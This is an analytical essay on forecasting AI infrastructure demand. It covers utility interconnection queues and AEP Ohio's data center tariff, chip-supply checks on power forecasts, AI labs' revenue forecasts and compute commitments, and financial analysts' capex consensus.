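Power plants and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centers, so developers look for a utility that can deliver power early, and the easiest way to find one is to ask several at once. London Economics International quotes a former Texas utility commissioner who said that when a place in the queue is cheap enough, "you'll buy queue positions all day long." It also quotes a former Google engineering director who said there were five to ten times more requests than data centers being built.

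Utilities try to correct for this by giving each request a probability, but their combined forecast can still be too high. Suppose a developer needs 500 megawatts for one data center and asks five utilities, each of which has a 30% chance of delivering on time. The raw requests add up to 2,500 megawatts. If each utility correctly counts 30% of its request, the total is still 750 megawatts, more than the developer would ever use. The chance that at least one utility delivers is 83%, so expected demand is only about 416 megawatts, and the combined forecast is 80% too high.

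Someone has to compare the lists to avoid counting duplicates. PJM can't easily do this, because developers often keep their names and plans confidential, and some of the duplicates are in other regions. C.C. Wei has an easier job at TSMC because he can see the plans of nearly all the competing chip designers.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because it had too many requests. In 2024 it asked the state to make developers pay for at least 90 to 95% of their projected demand for ten years (RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others proposed a rival settlement. In July 2025 the state commission sided with the utility, approving a somewhat softer version of its proposal (PUCO, 2025), and told it to lift the moratorium.

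The tariff, or set of prices and terms, applies to new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. Customers sign a 12-year contract and, after a four-year ramp-up, pay for at least 85% of their reserved capacity, whether or not they use it. Leaving early costs three years of minimum payments. Customers without very strong credit must also post collateral equal to half the minimum charges, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

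Existing applicants had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study, or they were moved to the end of the queue. The law firm Vorys expected the fee to be $10,000 to $100,000.

| Stage | Data center load (GW) | What applicants had committed |
|---|---|---|
| Original queue | Over 30 | Little or nothing |
| Study requests, September 2025 | 13.0 | Study fee |
| Signed contracts, February 2026 | 5.6 | 12 years of minimum payments |

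More than half of the queue disappeared when applicants had to pay a fee of at most about $100,000. A 500-megawatt data center costs around $25 billion, so a developer who wouldn't pay the fee must have thought the project had almost no chance in Ohio. More than half of the remaining load disappeared when applicants saw the contracts.

Like turbine deposits, the contracts are still cheap compared with a data center. If the charges were $100 per kilowatt a year, a 500-megawatt customer would owe at least $42.5 million a year, and leaving would cost about $128 million, or 0.5% of the cost of the data center. A hyperscaler could sign such a contract despite serious doubts, but a small developer hoping to resell the site could not. The tariff probably removed more speculators than hyperscalers with uncertain plans.

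This isn't a clean experiment. Some serious projects may have moved to states with easier terms, or left because AEP Ohio couldn't connect them soon enough. Some of the requests were also old, because the queue had built up during a two-year moratorium.

In *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, Evans (2026) reported the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's objection that the 30 gigawatts had never been a planning forecast. The objection is fair, and the forecast that AEP (2025) sent to PJM in September 2025 is a better test. AEP counted only the 13 gigawatts of study requests and reduced them to 85%, which gave 11.1 gigawatts. The contracts signed by February come to 4.8 gigawatts on the same basis, so AEP's forecast was more than twice what customers signed for, even though it excluded most of the queue.

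However, AEP Ohio had already signed 12.2 gigawatts of contracts before the tariff, and demand for new ones soon returned. In October 2026, AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose by 22% to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of a 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio by SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). That project is nearly twice as large as all the contracts signed under the tariff by February. It comes with about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, so it would draw much less power from existing plants than its size suggests.

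The 84 gigawatts are about ten times the large load that PJM measured in July 2025, although AEP also serves Texas and other areas outside PJM. By August, AEP had secured 13 gigawatts of gas turbines. Other companies will supply some of the power, but the full 84 gigawatts is unlikely to arrive on schedule.

### Rules in other states

Other utilities have adopted similar terms, but few have published results as clear as Ohio's. London Economics International found minimum bills of 50 to 85% of contracted capacity, for periods of one year to a proposed 30 years. These differences make utilities' totals as hard to compare as other suppliers' backlogs.

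Texas passed a law in June 2025 that makes customers of 75 megawatts or more pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. ERCOT's queue kept growing and passed 200 gigawatts later that year, though regulators were still writing the detailed rules. The required disclosures don't cover duplicate requests in other states.

In 2024 Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler, warned Georgia's regulators that overestimating data center demand could lead to too many fossil fuel plants, and advised them to rely mainly on mature projects with firm commitments. Microsoft would have helped pay for the extra plants through its electricity bills, so it had a financial reason to favor cautious forecasts.

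### Checking the forecasts against chip supply

A data center without chips uses very little electricity, so chip production limits how fast data center demand can grow. London Economics International used this limit to test utilities' forecasts in July 2025. It added up data center forecasts covering 77% of the American power sector and found growth of 57 gigawatts from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated how many AI chips the world could make and how much power each would need, including cooling and other equipment. By its estimate, new chips would need 63 gigawatts worldwide, so the United States would have to receive more than 90% of them to meet the forecasts. Because the country bought less than half of the world's chips, the firm concluded that the forecasts weren't credible.

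The client was the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was concerned about unnecessary power plants and pipelines. The calculation was a good idea, but it assumed that AI chip output would grow by only 10.7% a year. The firm considered this generous because the chip industry as a whole had grown by 6.1% a year over the previous decade. TSMC was then forecasting that its AI revenue would grow by around 45% a year, and it later raised that forecast. The table uses the firm's starting point of about 8 gigawatts of new chips in 2025 and changes only the growth rate.

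| Yearly growth in AI chip output | Power for new chips worldwide, 2025–2030 (GW) | Share needed for 57 GW in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 63 | 90% |
| 30% | 102 | 56% |
| 50% | 167 | 34% |

Revenue grows faster than power use when chip prices rise, so 50% may be too high. But even at 30% the American forecasts are no longer absurd. The firm had used its chip supply forecast to argue that the power forecasts were too high, but the mismatch was mostly due to its chip forecast being too low.

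*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and more useful check because it estimates electricity use from actual and expected chip shipments. It projects that American data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843, up from 192 in 2024. In the central estimate, average load rises by 52 gigawatts. If data centers run on average at 80% of their peak demand, the peak would rise by about 65 gigawatts, which matches the analysts' figure that Wilson and colleagues preferred to the utilities' 90.

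This suggests that utilities' forecast in late 2025 was nearly 40% too high, though the top of the range, an addition of roughly 93 gigawatts, would justify it. Smith and colleagues used shipment data through November 2025, before TSMC, ASML and Micron raised their plans in 2026, so an updated estimate would probably be higher.

### The case for a high forecast

Utilities reply that underestimating demand is more dangerous than overestimating it. A chipmaker's customers can wait when supply runs short, but a grid operator without enough power on a hot afternoon has to cut people off. PJM (2026) warned in May that demand from data centers was growing faster than new generation. For the year starting in mid-2027, it expected to fall about 2.6 gigawatts short of the reserves it wants, even after lowering its demand forecast.

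The newsvendor rule supports the utilities here. Suppose a kilowatt of spare capacity costs $100 a year, a shortage would last 50 hours, and each missing kilowatt-hour costs customers $10. Being one kilowatt short then costs $500, or $400 after subtracting the $100 saved by not building it. The critical ratio is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, so the region should build enough capacity for an 80% chance of meeting demand, which is more capacity than it expects to need.

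AEP has a different argument for counting customers who haven't signed. It can't offer them a contract until PJM has planned the transmission lines, and PJM won't plan lines for demand that isn't in the forecast. AEP calls this a "circular reference" and says including the unsigned load in the forecast lets it break the circle.

Both arguments justify building extra capacity, but not presenting a cautious plan as the expected outcome. PJM already adds a reserve margin to its forecast, so customers pay twice for the same precaution if utilities also inflate their numbers. Data centers can also reduce the risk of blackouts by agreeing to use their own generators or pause some work when the grid is short of power. PJM now separates firm load from load that it can interrupt. If planners underestimate interruptible demand, some chips will sit idle for a few hours a year, which is a much smaller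 problem than a blackout.

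## AI labs and cloud companies: what they said and what they bought

Most of the AI orders that reach foundries, memory makers, turbine makers and utilities start with a few labs and hyperscalers. These companies see new models and new customers months before any supplier does, so their forecasts ought to be better than a supplier's. But they also have more reason to exaggerate, because a bold forecast helps them raise money and encourages suppliers to build. Their purchases help show which forecasts they were willing to act on.

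### Which forecasts came true

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to a million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030. xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 that September, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The 2024 forecast was easy because companies were already building sites of that size. The 2026 forecast was harder, and it looks close to correct. An Amazon data center that Anthropic uses had the equivalent of 690,000 H100s by March 2026, up from 300,000 nine months earlier. At that percentage growth rate, it would have passed a million in about July.

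Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI investment was less accurate. He expected about $500 billion worldwide in 2026. Early that year, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put the planned capex of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft alone at $600 billion, and that of the whole supply chain at around $1 trillion. Some of this money was for later years, such as Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, but Aschenbrenner's forecast was probably still too low.

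*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. On that path, the world would add about 23 million in 2026. A gigawatt of Nvidia's 2025 servers is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, so this would take about 23 gigawatts. Dylan Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which is nearly enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the whole industry's additions at only 10 to 15 gigawatts, or about half the required amount. The two may have been counting different things, but the gap shows how uncertain even the current year's total is.

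Sam Altman's best-known goal is for OpenAI to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, but nobody can score it because he gave no date. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports that he hopes to reach it eventually. At $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $2.6 trillion a year, about 100 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in early 2026. In the explosive-growth scenario in Dwarkesh Podcast's essay on the buildout, the leading company reaches a gigawatt a week in 2036. Romeo Dean, who coauthored the essay, had worked on the *AI 2027* compute forecast.

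OpenAI forecast its own revenue fairly well. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that the company expected 2025 revenue of $11.6 billion. It took in about $13 billion.

Anthropic's forecasts were much too low. The Information reported in February 2025 that the company expected revenue of $12 billion in 2027, or $34.5 billion if things went very well. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the company's goal for the end of 2026 was $20–26 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year). By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was $68 billion.

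That goal assumed two- to threefold growth in 2026. Amodei's figures, which The Decoder reported, show revenue rising from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. (The last figure must be annualized, because Anthropic's actual sales in the third quarter of 2025 were $1.4 billion.) Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so Anthropic's planners expected growth to slow sharply in 2026.

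| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Aschenbrenner | Largest cluster equal to 1 million H100s in 2026 | 690,000 by March 2026 |
| June 2024, Aschenbrenner | AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 | Four hyperscalers alone planned $600 billion |
| September 2024, OpenAI | 2025 revenue of $11.6 billion | About $13 billion |
| February 2025, Anthropic | 2027 revenue of $12 billion, at best $34.5 billion | $33 billion in nine months of 2026 |
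| April 2025, *AI 2027* | Computing equal to 100 million H100s by December 2027 | Not yet due |
| September 2025, Altman | A gigawatt a week | No date, so nobody can score it |
| October 2025, Anthropic | $20–26 billion annualized by the end of 2026 | $68 billion in the third quarter |
| February 2026, Amodei | Industry builds about 300 gigawatts in 2029 | Not yet due |
| February 2026, Amodei | Trillions of dollars in AI revenue before 2030 | Not yet due |

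Anthropic's forecasting misses look a lot like those of TSMC, Micron and GE Vernova. Anthropic knew more about its own product than any of them did, but it still underestimated demand by a factor of about three over little more than a year.

### OpenAI signed early, Anthropic held back

OpenAI announced the $500 billion Stargate project with Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati investor MGX in January 2025. By November, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, about 70 times its annualized revenue. OpenAI bought from almost anyone who could deliver, including SoftBank's energy business, which Dylan Patel says had never built a data center.

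Many investors doubted that OpenAI could pay. Shares of Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave fell in late 2025. According to Dylan Patel, suppliers turned down new deals with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money. They came back after OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026.

Anthropic contracted for less computing power than OpenAI, mostly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had significantly less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, though probably the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

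In a February 2026 interview with podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei explained why Anthropic had not bought enough computing for another two years of tenfold growth. A lab has to reserve data centers one or two years ahead. Anthropic had about $10 billion in annualized revenue at the start of 2026, which would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027 if it kept growing tenfold a year. Anthropic could have ordered computing to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. So he bought just enough to do well if growth was strong. He added that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet."

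### Does the caution fit the timelines?

Dwarkesh Patel thought this explanation didn't fit Amodei's other statements. Anthropic had predicted AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center," and he had a hunch it was one or two years away. Dwarkesh Patel argued that such a workforce would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so anyone who expected it should buy as much computing power as possible. He thought Amodei was buying as if trillions in revenue were ten years away.

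Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure about when the revenue would arrive, because clinical trials, regulators and slow-moving companies would delay the use of even a brilliant AI. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or possibly by five.

A small model can test whether both positions fit together. Suppose a lab can buy either $300 billion or $1 trillion of computing a year, the two amounts Amodei compared. If it buys the larger amount and revenue comes a year late, it goes bankrupt and is worth nothing. If it buys the smaller amount, assume that it is worth the same whether revenue is late or not. Let p be the probability that revenue arrives on time, and let G be how many times more the lab would then be worth if it had made the larger purchase. The larger purchase is better on average if

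p × G > 1

If G is 3.3, because the larger purchase provides 3.3 times as much computing, then p has to be above 30%. Amodei called it roughly an even bet that the technology would arrive within one to three years. If he also saw an even chance that large revenue would follow quickly enough, p would be 25%, and he should buy the smaller amount. That choice would be consistent with his stated 95% confidence that the technology would arrive within ten years.

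So the charge of inconsistency narrowly fails for purchases in 2027. If both probabilities were 60% instead of 50%, p would be 36%, and a lab that cared only about its average value would take the gamble. Competition could also raise G if the lab with the most computing took most of the market, as Dwarkesh Patel pointed out. But a cautious lab can rent more computing later at a higher price, which lowers G. If G is 2, p has to be above 50% to justify the gamble. Reasonable people with almost the same view of AI could make very different purchases, so Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence about what Amodei believed.

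His bankruptcy example is also too dramatic. A lab with $800 billion in revenue and slightly too much computing could rent some of it out, as Elon Musk's SpaceX did in 2026 when it rented the Memphis site to Anthropic. The danger is much greater if demand comes late for the whole industry, because every lab would have spare computing and nobody would want to rent it. Amodei's other example is more convincing. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, Anthropic would have $250 billion in revenue at the end of 2027 and a computing bill four times as large.

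Dwarkesh Patel's argument is stronger for 2029. Amodei said he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030, so a delay of a year or two matters less by then. Amodei answered that the industry as a whole would be building about 300 gigawatts in 2029, which implies spending in the trillions. Anthropic also didn't need to sign for 2029 data centers in early 2026. But if every lab waits until 2027 to commit, TSMC will already have planned its 2029 capacity without them. A lab with Amodei's beliefs should at least have been paying deposits to suppliers with long lead times, since deposits cost very little compared with a data center. Dylan Patel describes Google doing that with turbines and land.

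### What caution cost Anthropic

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and updated the filing in November with its third-quarter results. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second. If revenue grew by the same 47% in the fourth quarter, it would reach $25 billion, or $100 billion at an annual rate. That rate would match the tenfold growth for 2026 that Amodei had thought too risky to plan for.

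Anthropic had to find more computing quickly. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term contracts. According to the filing, these cost "significantly more" than multiyear contracts. Computing costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48%.

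Dylan Patel had described this problem early in the year. Running an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years. Long contracts at around $2 an hour were normal in 2024, but some labs were now paying up to $2.40 for chips that were two or three years old. If Anthropic's short-term computing cost 20 to 50% more than it would have under a long contract, the extra expense was between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion in the quarter, or 5 to 10% of revenue.

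That is expensive, but Anthropic could afford it. It reported an operating loss of $567 million, but would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Buying too little computing reduced its profit margin, whereas buying far too much could have bankrupted it. Dylan Patel still expected Anthropic to end 2026 with five or six gigawatts, only slightly less than OpenAI.

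The real cost may be higher, because a lab that is short of computing also loses customers. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though computing was probably not the only cause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI's models had become more competitive and some customers disliked Anthropic's recent ones.

The results also complicate a rule that Amodei offered in February, that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because customers fill computers it had meant to use for research, and a loss when it has overestimated demand. The second quarter fits the rule, with an operating profit of $974 million two years earlier than Anthropic had told investors to expect one. In the third quarter Anthropic was still short of computing, but its margins fell because it was buying at the last minute. An outsider could have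 mistaken the smaller profit for a sign of weak demand, when it resulted from strong demand.

### How much has Anthropic now committed?

By November Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of this is subject to conditions or termination rights, and that some payments run to 2045. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

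Paying the total would require less growth than a transformed economy would bring. Anthropic owes $682 billion, excluding the conditional part, or about $68 billion a year if it falls due evenly over ten years. With computing at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $118 billion a year, less than twice its level in the third quarter. If it had to pay everything within six years, including the conditional part and the payments outside the total, it would need revenue of about $300 billion a year.

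These amounts are close to what Amodei described in February as the slow case, in which Anthropic or its industry reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and the trillions come later. The commitments therefore show that Anthropic expects to keep growing, but not whether it expects trillions.

An individual contract can also commit the buyer to much less than its headline value. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), so at the full monthly rate Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. This suits a buyer unsure when it will need the computers, but SpaceX can take them back on the same notice.

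### Nvidia ordered early and Google ordered late

Nvidia secured most of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by ordering before its rivals. Dylan Patel says Nvidia placed orders it couldn't cancel or return, sometimes with deposits, well before Google or Amazon asked for similar amounts. By early 2026 Nvidia had about $90 billion in long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. When TSMC checked whether circuit-board and memory suppliers could support Nvidia's plans, it found that Nvidia had reserved capacity with them too.

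Google was slower. In the third quarter of 2025 it raised its orders for TPUs, its own AI chips, several times in six weeks, and had to explain the sudden increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which was buying about a million TPUs. Some researchers at Google DeepMind thought the sale was insane. Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic's computing team, whose leaders had come from Google, saw the coming shortage before Google did.

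Later in 2025 Google's new Gemini models became popular, and Google asked TSMC for more capacity. TSMC replied that 2026 was sold out, apart from perhaps another 5 to 10%. Dylan Patel pieced this account together from data on orders and data centers and calls it his own narrative, so the details may be wrong. But it fits what Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that autumn. Stratechery quotes her as expecting demand and supply to remain tight through 2026.

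Google ordered too late even though it had one of the world's leading AI labs and more money than any startup. Mark Zuckerberg similarly said that Meta kept building capacity for what it thought was an aggressive assumption and then needing more. As at AT&T in the 1990s, the people who understood the technology best didn't necessarily set the budget.

Nvidia's orders are even harder to read as a forecast of AI capability. Dylan Patel doubts that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects AI to become as powerful as Amodei and Altman do, and says Huang doesn't believe that AI will fully automate software development. Yet Nvidia made firmer commitments to chip supply than companies that expect more from AI. It could take that risk because it sells to nearly every large AI company. If Anthropic buys fewer chips than expected, OpenAI or Meta may take them, while a lab that overestimates its own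 revenue has no such protection. Nvidia could also see data centers under construction that would need chips, and it wanted to supply them. Its orders were very good evidence of demand for accelerators in the next two years, but almost no evidence about whether AI would soon match a Nobel Prize winner.

### Who loses if a lab can't pay?

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts, and the customer then buys from that supplier. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Forlini (2026) points out in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic and are its suppliers, customers and competitors.

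These deals resemble Lucent's loans to telephone companies but differ in important ways. Amazon's new investment would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend with Amazon. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, so it hadn't simply passed investors' money back to suppliers. Lucent's borrowers had little revenue, whereas Anthropic's customers were paying for more computing than the company had planned to buy.

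Guarantees weaken the evidence more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company that borrowed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. In October, Broadcom accepted similar terms on a $63 billion deal.

Broadcom can gain from such a guarantee even if it has serious doubts about the customer, just as equipment makers could gain from lending to telephone companies. The guarantee lets Anthropic lease more than lenders would otherwise trust it with. Neither company has to be very confident for the deal to go ahead.

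Lenders without a guarantee are a better source. They lent the other $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. If they expected to lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 points would compensate them for an added default risk of about 2.75% a year, or 13% over the five-year lease. If they expected to recover half, the added risk over the lease would be about 25%. Lenders usually also want to be paid for bearing uncertainty, so their actual estimate was probably lower. They seem to have thought that Anthropic would most likely keep paying through about 2031, a fairly moderate belief about AI.

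Labs have a reason to announce large numbers when they are raising money. Altman's $1.4 trillion figure impressed investors and suppliers long before OpenAI had to pay most of it. If demand fails, OpenAI can't lose more than it has, and its suppliers and their lenders would bear the remaining losses. Anthropic's prospectus is more trustworthy than an announcement because securities law punishes false statements, but it is also meant to sell shares. The $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on expensive short-term computing is harder to explain as salesmanship. It lowered profits just before the company went public, so the need for computing was almost certainly real, at least in that quarter.

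Anthropic's customers have committed to very little. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future sales, roughly 1% of the spending it had promised by November. It has been trying to move large customers to multiyear contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. Until more sign, a supplier that asks its customers' customers about demand, as C.C. Wei does, will eventually reach businesses that haven't promised to buy anything next year.

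## Financial analysts and market prices

Analysts at banks and research firms follow nearly every large company in the AI supply chain. They can compare a hyperscaler's budget with TSMC's sales and Micron's prices, and unlike suppliers, they have no factories to fill. The average of their forecasts for a company is the consensus estimate. Analysts have underestimated AI spending about as badly as suppliers have, so a forecaster still has reason to study suppliers' plans.

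### Three low forecasts in a row

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected hyperscalers' capex to grow by about 20% over the year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). It grew by more than 50% in both years. The table converts the expected growth into dollars using the yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

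| Year | Consensus at the start of the year | Outcome | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $185 billion | $241 billion | 23% |
| 2025 | About $289 billion | $416 billion | 30% |
| 2026 | About $540 billion | $777–800 billion (latest estimates) | 31–33% |

The 2026 forecast comes from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, which reports that the consensus rose by $127 billion to $667 billion during the reporting season early in the year. Before the previous season, in autumn 2025, it was $465 billion, or about 40% below the latest estimates. Goldman and Vanguard may not count exactly the same companies, but the difference must be small. Goldman's $667 billion was 62% more than its 2025 figure, which works out at $412 billion.

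Analysts kept expecting capex growth to slow. In December 2025 they thought yearly growth would fall from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026. A forecaster who assumed that the previous year's growth would continue would have been only about 10% too low in both 2025 and 2026. But the same method would have been 38% too low in 2024, because capex had fallen slightly in 2023 and the method would have predicted another small fall.

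There were good reasons to expect a slowdown. Finviz reports that spending $667 billion would use up about 92% of the cash from the hyperscalers' operations, a higher share than during the dot-com boom. To keep increasing their spending, the companies would have to borrow or earn much more.

Vanguard's figures show analysts expecting about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth through 2030. The 300 gigawatts that Dario Amodei forecasts for 2029 would cost about $15 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. The two figures cover different sets of companies, but that can't explain most of the gap. But the figures for the later years are weak evidence of what analysts believe, because few analysts publish detailed forecasts that far ahead, and their recommendations mostly depend on the next year or two.

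Hyperscaler capex is also an imperfect measure of AI investment, because it includes warehouses and ordinary servers and leaves out private companies and most of Asia. Goldman Sachs later adjusted for this and estimated AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion worldwide, of which $581 billion was in the United States.

### Nvidia's data center sales

Analysts' forecasts for Nvidia started out even worse but improved quickly. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2025 mostly covers 2024. Analysts usually estimate total revenue for the year, and they expected roughly $30 billion for fiscal 2024, a little over $90 billion for fiscal 2025 and about $195 billion for fiscal 2026. Subtracting the actual sales of Nvidia's other businesses gives an approximate forecast for data centers.

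| Fiscal year | Implied data center forecast, a year ahead | Outcome | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $17 billion | $47.5 billion | 65% |
| 2025 | About $77 billion | $115 billion | 33% |
| 2026 | About $173 billion | $194 billion | 11% |

By early 2025, analysts knew that Nvidia could sell nearly every accelerator TSMC could package, so they could base their forecasts on supply. That may explain why they predicted Nvidia's sales more accurately than hyperscalers' budgets. Still, S&P Global (2025) found such a wide range of forecasts for Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips, that it expected volatility to continue until the range narrowed. The average forecast was close to the actual figure partly because high and low forecasts offset each other.

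### Why the consensus follows guidance

In May 2023 analysts expected Nvidia to sell about $7.2 billion of products in the quarter ending in July. Nvidia then forecast $11 billion, and analysts raised their estimates to about that level, almost entirely because of the company's forecast. Nvidia sold $13.5 billion, about $2.5 billion more than the revised estimates.

Analysts' estimates of hyperscalers' 2026 capex moved in the same way. The consensus rose by $62 billion during the late-2025 reporting season, by about $13 billion before the next season began, and by $127 billion during that season. About 94% of the total increase came while companies were reporting results and announcing plans. If analysts had been learning much from suppliers or from new AI models, they would have revised their estimates more between seasons.

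This can lead both a company and analysts to underestimate its spending, as happened with Google's parent company, Alphabet. In November 2024 analysts expected Alphabet to spend $58.7 billion in 2025, 14% more than they expected for 2024 (S&P Global, 2025). In February 2025 Alphabet announced a budget of $75 billion. Fierce Network's *Alphabet, Microsoft can’t keep up with cloud demand* reports that expectations for all hyperscalers then rose by 12% to about $315 billion, before Amazon had reported. Alphabet ended up spending about $91 billion, and the hyperscalers as a group spent $416 billion.

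An analyst has little to gain from departing from a company's guidance. An analyst who ignores it and turns out wrong has to explain the error alone, instead of sharing it with the company and most rival analysts. Companies also update their guidance every few months, so an analyst who waits for the next update is seldom out of date for long.

Averaging many forecasts therefore helps less than it seems. Suppose each analyst's forecast is the company's guidance plus a small personal adjustment, and the adjustments are up as often as down. The average of 40 such forecasts is almost exactly the guidance, including any error in it. A forecaster who treats guidance and the consensus as two independent sources that agree counts the same evidence twice, as carriers did with UUNET's claim about internet traffic.

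Analysts who used all the available information would also find it hard to predict their own next revision, because they would already have made any change they could predict. But in December 2025 Goldman could see that estimates for 2026 would probably keep rising. It compared AI spending with earlier technology booms as a share of the economy and found that the consensus estimate of $527 billion could be as much as $200 billion too low. The later increase was slightly more than that, though some of it came from decisions the hyperscalers hadn't yet made in December.

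### TSMC's 2027 budget as a test

TSMC's capex for 2027 is an unusually good test of analysts because they have had to forecast it without official guidance. Zhang reports that in October 2026 the company told investors it was too early to give figures for years after 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | TSMC's 2027 capex |
|---|---|---|
| August | Consensus | $75 billion |
| August | Bank of America | $78 billion, possibly $80–85 billion |
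| October | Average in Bloomberg's survey | $75 billion |
| October | Goldman Sachs | $85 billion |
| October | UBS | $90 billion |
| November | Consensus | About $80 billion |
| November | Bank of America | $83 billion, possibly $80–90 billion |

Bank of America relies on the spending that TSMC's board approves, because the board has to approve a budget before the company orders equipment. Hsieh (2026, in Chinese) reports in *TSMC's 2027 capital spending could reach $85 billion* that approvals in the first three quarters of 2026 were 99% higher than a year earlier. Buildings and cleanrooms made up 35% of recent approvals, down from an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025, and this shift toward machines strengthens the evidence.

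In November TSMC's board approved another $41 billion, according to TMTPost's *Bank of America expects TSMC's 2027 capex could reach $90 billion* (in Chinese). By then the consensus was about $5 billion higher than the October survey average, so analysts again seem to have raised their forecasts after a company disclosure.

The forecasts imply very different growth rates for TSMC. If capex stays at 35% of revenue, capex of $75 billion in 2027 would imply sales growth of about 22% that year, and $90 billion would imply about 46%. TSMC usually announces its budget in January, which will show which forecast was closest to the company's plan. Actual spending won't be known for another year and may differ from the plan, since TSMC raised its budget halfway through 2026.

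### Why chip shares fell in July 2026

On July 16, 2026, TSMC reported record revenue and profit, raised its capex budget and promised another $100 billion for Arizona. Its American shares fell that day, by more than 2% according to The Daily Upside's *Wall Street Balks at TSMC's $100 Billion Bet on Growing AI Demand* and by 4% according to Constantin (2026), in *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue*. Analysts apparently took the announcement in the opposite way from shareholders. Visible Alpha (2026), which collects analysts' estimates, found that they responded by raising their forecasts of TSMC's capex and lowering those of its free cash flow, and thought the revisions showed growing confidence in AI demand.

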